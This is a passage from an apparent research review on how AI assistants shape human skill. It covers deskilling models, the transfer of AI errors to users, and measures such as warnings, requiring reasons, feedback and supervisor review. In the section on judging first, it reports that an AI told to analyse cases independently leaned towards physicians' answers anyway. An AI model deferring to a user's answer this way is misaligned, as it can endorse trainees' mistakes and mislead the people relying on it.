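When ρ is about 1, the range of b_a in which the population can get stuck shrinks from 0.33–0.93 to about 0.79–0.96, but people's skills grow further apart. An employer that tracks only average skill would not see this. Two populations can both have 40% AI users and an average skill of 0.6, even if nearly everyone in one is close to 0.6 and the other consists mostly of experts and people who can barely do the task alone.

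In the model, if developers reduce homogenization by making AI output more varied, c falls, which weakens the main reason to return to working alone. Cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 hardly changes when people adopt AI, but they then don't give it up until b_a falls to 0.65, instead of 0.79. Frigerio and colleagues argue that variety and skill are separate goals, and that improving one can make the other harder to recover.

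Huang and Vishnoi (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. They model a single learner who hands over more tasks whenever the AI does them better. The learner ends up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant, depending on where they start. Beginners are the most vulnerable, because even modest reliance can push them towards the unskilled outcome. Better AI raises the risk. With the paper's default numbers, a learner who matches an AI of skill 0.5 is on the dividing line between the two outcomes when handing over a third of the tasks. If both have skill 0.8, the formula puts the line at a ninth.

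*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to make and build skill through that effort. In the model, more AI assistance makes a person of any given skill more productive, but it can also reduce the number of highly skilled people enough that total output falls.

The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three assume that people lose skill, or fail to build it, when an assistant takes over the effort. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier work in which unpractised cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months. But the support agents who followed their assistant closely stayed faster during outages, and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear decline after their AI was removed. Both groups kept doing much of the work themselves, which corresponds to a high η in the model.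 With the numbers above, the simple version has no tipping point if AI users keep at least about 73% of full skill. Nobody knows the real value of η for most jobs.

The models also represent people as more or less skilled, but not as confidently holding false rules, which this kind of learner might pick up. Frigerio and colleagues keep the AI's quality fixed, although AI has been improving fast.

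### What usage data leave out

AI companies have large records of how people use their products, but those records don't show what people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes this as a "stock–formation gap," in which the data show people using the skills they already have but largely miss whether they are forming new ones. Anthropic's Economic Index, one of the best-known sources, draws on more than four million conversations, while the experiments that test people without AI have at most about a thousand participants each.

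Labels describing how students use an AI assistant are a poor substitute for testing what they learned. Anthropic classed about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as "direct", meaning that the student asked for something and received it with little further discussion. Some of those students may have studied the answer carefully afterwards and others may have handed it in unread, but the conversation looks the same in both cases.

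Finished work can be a misleading sign of how much students have learned. After ChatGPT came out, students on one online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The unsupervised scores alone would have suggested that students were learning more. The difference was visible because the platform had built-in supervised tests, which general-purpose chatbots lack. The comparison is between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

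The paper proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to separate tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. Such data would also help to test Frigerio's model. Once a population has settled, the model predicts that the difference in average unaided skill between people who work alone and AI users equals

variance of skill / [(1 − η) × x × (1 − x)]

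An employer that knows which of its staff normally use AI could estimate η by testing everyone once without it, provided the model fits the staff reasonably well.

To trace errors to the assistant, researchers would need to go beyond testing general skill and match each person's unaided mistakes to the wrong suggestions they had received. They would also need to test colleagues who had never used the assistant.

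## What reduces the transfer of errors

The simplest way to keep people from learning an assistant's mistakes is to warn them that it makes some. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments, using the tissue samples from their earlier work. An invented AI again labelled 60 samples, always mislabelling one of the six types, and was then switched off for the last 25.

### Warnings about AI error

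The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The true error rate was 16.7%. The second and third experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online. Everyone who used the AI read that such systems can help reduce human error, and the warned groups also read that AI is not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment added people who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

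| Experiment | Group | Errors on the mislabelled type, with the AI's advice | Errors on the same type, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

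Warned people repeated the AI's mistake less often in every comparison, but in the unaided tests of the first and third experiments, the difference was not statistically significant. For the third, Vicente and Matute point out that the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. That doesn't show that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other.

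Combining the experiments makes a stronger case. Comparing the "20% wrong" group and the two warned groups with people who had no warning, the unaided gaps were about 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. The published standard deviations imply standard errors of about 4.9, 4.5 and 4.6 points. The average gap is therefore about 12 points, with a standard error of

√(4.9² + 4.5² + 4.6²) / 3 ≈ 2.7 points

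So a warning seems to cut the errors people carry over by roughly half, at least in a test a few minutes later.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The evidence for this is weak, since the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. Students who read no figure followed the AI's errors most, yet afterwards gave the most accurate estimate of its error rate (22%), so knowing roughly how often an AI fails evidently does not make people check the right cases.

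Warned people did not seem to refuse good advice. Their error rates on the other five types were about the same as everyone else's, though most of those samples were easy enough to get right without the AI. The best test is a type in the third experiment that people without the AI got wrong 13% of the time. With correct labels, unwarned people got 3% wrong and warned people 5%, so the warned group kept most of the benefit. A warning can still do harm when the AI is good. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

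### Why warnings work on some tasks and not others

Warnings did not reduce the influence of the slanted autocomplete suggestions, perhaps because people have no known rule for checking an opinion, as they do for a tissue sample.

The tissue experiments partly test this explanation, because samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells had no right answer either. On those samples, people in the first experiment gave the AI's wrong label 45% of the time after the "20% wrong" message and 54% without it. In the second experiment, the figures were 59% with a warning and 66% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, which fits the explanation. But both were in the expected direction, with standard errors of about 8 and 6 points, so the warning may have helped on these samples too, though less.

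Research on medical diagnosis suggests that people can adopt an AI's errors on factual questions as well as on matters of opinion. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% of them used. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free suggestions. The physicians could check each case against medical knowledge, but that takes far more work than judging which colour of cell is more common. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

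People are probably less likely to pick up an assistant's error if they can check the answer. Trattner (2026) makes this ability a condition of the theory in *Verification Learning Theory*, since people can check an answer only if they already know how. Beginners may therefore learn little when an assistant errs unless someone explains the mistake. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Even the experts lost nearly half of their accuracy, so knowledge is only a partial defence.

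This is awkward for anyone training beginners. A warning costs a sentence, but it helps most on tasks that the learner can already do.

### Judging first and giving reasons

A more demanding measure is to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Trattner cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this made people less likely to rely on the AI when they should not. Nguyen also argues for it in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, a post on the British Medical Journal's blog, because a trainee who always starts from the AI's list of diagnoses never practises making one. This is an argument about never-skilling, and Nguyen cites no trial to support it.

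Judging a case before consulting an AI can have drawbacks. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, some still in training, to consult a version of GPT-4 either from the start of each case or after writing down their own answers. Overall scores were 85% for those who consulted the AI first and 82% for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who judged first scored 8.9 points lower. They also took 57 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group, which averaged about ten and a half minutes, though this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

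The AI scored close to 90% alone, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary resources, so a physician who stuck to a first answer was often refusing good advice. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their trial shows the drawback of judging first but not how well it protects against errors. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it leaned towards that answer anyway. An AI that does this could endorse a trainee's mistake. Software could prevent this by withholding the trainee's answer until the AI has given its own.

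Answering first also protects people only if they trust their own answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. Beginners will often have little confidence in their first answers.

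Judging before seeing an AI's answer does not reliably stop people from learning its bias either. Glickman and Sharot's participants always judged the faces first, and their initial answers still drifted towards the network's. *Who Does What?* reports that, in some studies, forcing people to think first made automation bias worse.

Better evidence, from a study of students, supports asking people to justify their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. Four suggestions were sound. The other four had planted flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion,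 and 64 to do the same and write a reason for each decision.

Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), so they did not simply become more suspicious. On average, each student who gave reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion:

4 × (0.65 − 0.41) ≈ 1

Requiring reasons raised the median time students spent on the eight decisions from two minutes to about five, leaving out students who accepted everything. Three extra minutes is not much for a research proposal, but few call centres would accept that delay in every chat.

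Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Most of those who rejected the illogical reading of results had spotted the flaw, which a careful reader could find in the suggestion itself. When students rejected the irrelevant data source or the unsuitable structure, they often wrote only that the change was unnecessary. This pattern fits Trattner's point about knowledge, and so does the fact that students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions.

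All the students had also seen a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but those who did not have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed advice. Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not help either. About 31% of those who did so without giving reasons accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group that could accept everything with a single choice. Tao and colleagues did not test the students later without the AI, so the trial shows that requiring reasons reduces automation bias, but not whether it reduces bias transmission.

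### Feedback and explanations

People check an automated aid's advice more if they have seen the aid fail than if they have only heard that it can fail, according to research Trattner cites. An instructor could let trainees encounter a few of the assistant's errors early and then reveal the right answers. But the feedback needs to be about the cases the AI gets wrong. In Cabitza and Vicente's simulated diagnosis experiment, feedback after every case hardly changed medical students' overall accuracy.

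The source and timing of an explanation also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that the AI's own written reasoning made people more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Participants learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. When they answered first and then saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they learned no more than those told only whether they were right. They may have skipped the reasoning because they already had the recommendation.

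In October 2026, Trattner published a theory meant to explain such results. It concerns people who practise judging claims with an assistant and get a correct explanation from another source after each claim. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial was in trained athletes. The assistant says the evidence is insufficient. A learner can copy that verdict or check whether the people studied are the people the claim is about. Trattner proposes that learners retain mainly what they check. In this theory, doubting the assistant helps because it leads learners to check more, and a task that can't be completed without a check helps for the same reason. In the theory's strict form, learners learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. Even a check done wrongly counts, because the explanation then corrects it.

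The theory also predicts that warnings fade. If someone starts by believing that the assistant is right with probability ρ₀, and gives that belief the weight of κ observed verdicts, then after n verdicts, of which m were right, they will put its reliability at

(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

A person told to expect 80% accuracy, with κ = 10, would estimate the accuracy at (8 + 24) / 34 ≈ 94% after 24 correct verdicts in a row. Vicente and Matute's results only partly fit this prediction. In their third experiment, people who had been warned made the AI's errors more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, but in the first experiment the "20% wrong" group stayed about equally cautious throughout.

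Nobody has yet tested any of the theory's seven predictions. Trattner ran only simulations, which show what follows from the assumptions. In them, requiring people to check the assistant's work raised their unaided accuracy 90 days later by a median of 5.8 percentage points, and stating the assistant's error rate raised it by 2.4. The theory's distinctive prediction is that stating the error rate makes no difference once the task forces everyone to check. Trattner estimates that testing this well would take about 530 people per group. The warning experiments come close to testing another prediction, that people learn more when they believe the assistant can err, but participants got no explanations after each sample and were tested within minutes rather than months.

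Feedback can also address how people use the assistant. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received feedback meant to make them reflect on their own learning asked the AI for the solution less often and later did better without the AI. AI access without this feedback had made little difference to unaided scores (62% correct, compared with 65% for participants who had no access), so there was little lost skill to recover.

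### Practice without the AI

Scheduled practice without AI is a common proposal. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work but does not test this. Other industries have tried something similar for years. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), aviation regulators encouraged pilots to practise without automation but did not measure whether they did, while rules for nuclear reactors require operators to practise and take regular tests. No one has measured how much such practice preserves people's ability to detect faults.

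The evidence from AI is indirect. The support agents regularly answered chats without suggestions and kept some of their speed during outages. The Polish endoscopists also worked without AI on some days, yet found fewer adenomas on those days than they had before AI was introduced. If that decline was real, working unaided part of the time did not prevent it.

Unaided practice is better suited to preserving a skill than to removing a false rule. In one of Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, the learned errors did not fade during the unaided phase, presumably because people had no sign that they were wrong. A trainee who has learned an AI's mistake could work without the AI every Friday and keep repeating the mistake. Trainees therefore need correct answers to check their unaided work against, ideally on the kinds of cases the assistant is known to get wrong.

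Practising alone can also be dangerous or slow, and an assistant designed to teach may be a better compromise. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) had 60 learners practise parallel parking and racing in a driving simulator. In the best case, an assistant that steered them towards situations they could learn from improved their unaided driving seven times as much as ordinary shared control did. It also led to half as many collisions as practising alone. This is one of the few trials to compare unaided skill after different kinds of help.

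A simpler method is to give hints instead of answers. In the experiment with an unrestricted AI tutor for school mathematics, a second tutor that gave hints largely avoided the drop in exam scores, though that drop was uncertain. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests giving partial hints, delaying help or requiring a first attempt. In its logic puzzles, people asked the AI for help more often when they gave up little to get it, and those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available. Weaker players may have asked more, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

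### Discussing AI output with a supervisor

Medical educators' best-known proposal is DEFT-AI, which Abdulnour and colleagues set out in their 2025 review. The title of UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* spells out the acronym. The supervisor examines both the learner's reasoning and how the learner used the AI. In the version that the allergists' association AAAAI (2026) teaches to supervisors, the supervisor first asks the learner to think out loud. A trainee who has merely adopted the AI's diagnosis will probably struggle to do this, and the supervisor can then ask what evidence supports the diagnosis.

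The method is plausible partly because it could fix the weakness in Tao's trial, where a student could write "stronger evidence" on a form without anyone asking "stronger than what?" A supervisor can ask that, and can also supply knowledge that the trainee lacks. But no trial of DEFT-AI has shown that it leads trainees to make fewer of an assistant's errors, whether or not they are using the AI. Hayden and colleagues likewise recommend that teachers discuss AI-assisted cases with students afterwards, but their classroom exercise did not compare students who did and did not have such a discussion.

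The closest trial comes from surgical training. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with human instructors who used the AI's data to give personal feedback. The 88 medical students performed better with the human instructors and made fewer errors that risk bleeding or injury, according to Consultant360's *Can AI-Enhanced Expert Feedback Outperform Automated Tutoring in Surgical Simulation Training?* This supports keeping a person between the AI and the learner, as the European call centre did with its trainers. It does not show that the instructors caught the AI's mistakes, since they may have explained or motivated better.

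Several other proposals for medical training also await a test of whether they reduce learned errors:

- *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), based on a pilot in one residency programme, would have residents master writing notes before an AI drafts them, and then edit every draft.
- *From authoring to editing* would have students look for invented, missing or misattributed facts in an AI's notes after a simulated consultation.
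- *Generative AI in psychiatric education* would have learners justify each diagnosis they keep or drop from an AI's list, and have supervisors periodically read the learners' conversations with the AI.

All of these take up supervisors' time, which is scarce in most hospitals. Discussing only the cases where the trainee changed an answer after seeing the AI's would take less time. Those cases include both the AI's most useful corrections and its most harmful ones. However, this approach would miss trainees who had already learned the error and so agreed with the AI from the start.

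### What employers and developers can do

Measures that change the assistant do not depend on each beginner staying alert. However, none of the trials described here tested these measures on trainees, so the case for them is inferred from the experiments.

The first is to withhold suggestions where the system is weak, as the software company's assistant did when it had too little training data. A learner cannot pick up a wrong label that the system never shows. But beginners then get no help on unusual cases, where they may need it most. An endoscopist may also take the absence of a box to mean that the bowel is clear, so an assistant should state when it has no advice. And developers can only withhold suggestions where somebody has noticed that the system is weak.

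Finding an assistant's mistakes requires records of its use. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes regular audits of AI use across whole groups of trainees, and an employer could audit its assistant's logs in the same way. Random samples are a poor way to find a rare but systematic mistake. If an assistant always gets one type of case wrong, and that type makes up 2% of the work, a reviewer who reads 100 random cases will see about two examples and may take them for isolated slips. Sorting the logs by type of case and checking some of each would reveal the pattern much sooner.

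Correcting the model does not correct the people who learned from it, so employers should also tell past users when they find a mistake. To do this, they need a record of who saw the bad advice. The notice should name the error and give the correct rule, because a general reminder that AI can be wrong doesn't help people identify which habits to change. Such corrections may last. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, people's belief in a psychological myth was still lower two months after an AI had corrected it. A short email would probably be less effective than a tailored conversation, and employers could check whether it had worked by giving users a few practice cases of the affected type.

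Checking a model's answers against a second model's can flag some errors before anyone learns them. Suppose that each model is wrong in 20% of cases, that both are wrong in 10%, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' larger comparison. In 100 cases, the second model's answer would differ from 14 of the first model's 20 errors and would be the same wrong answer in the other six. It would also differ from ten of the first model's right answers, so a beginner would have to work out which answer, if either, was right in 24 cases.

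The six confirmed errors may be the more serious problem, because agreement between two systems looks like independent evidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment to measure the trade-off between more accurate decisions and pressure to conform when several AIs give advice. Sending disagreements to a senior colleague would mean the beginner doesn't have to choose between the models, but nobody would check the cases where both made the same mistake.
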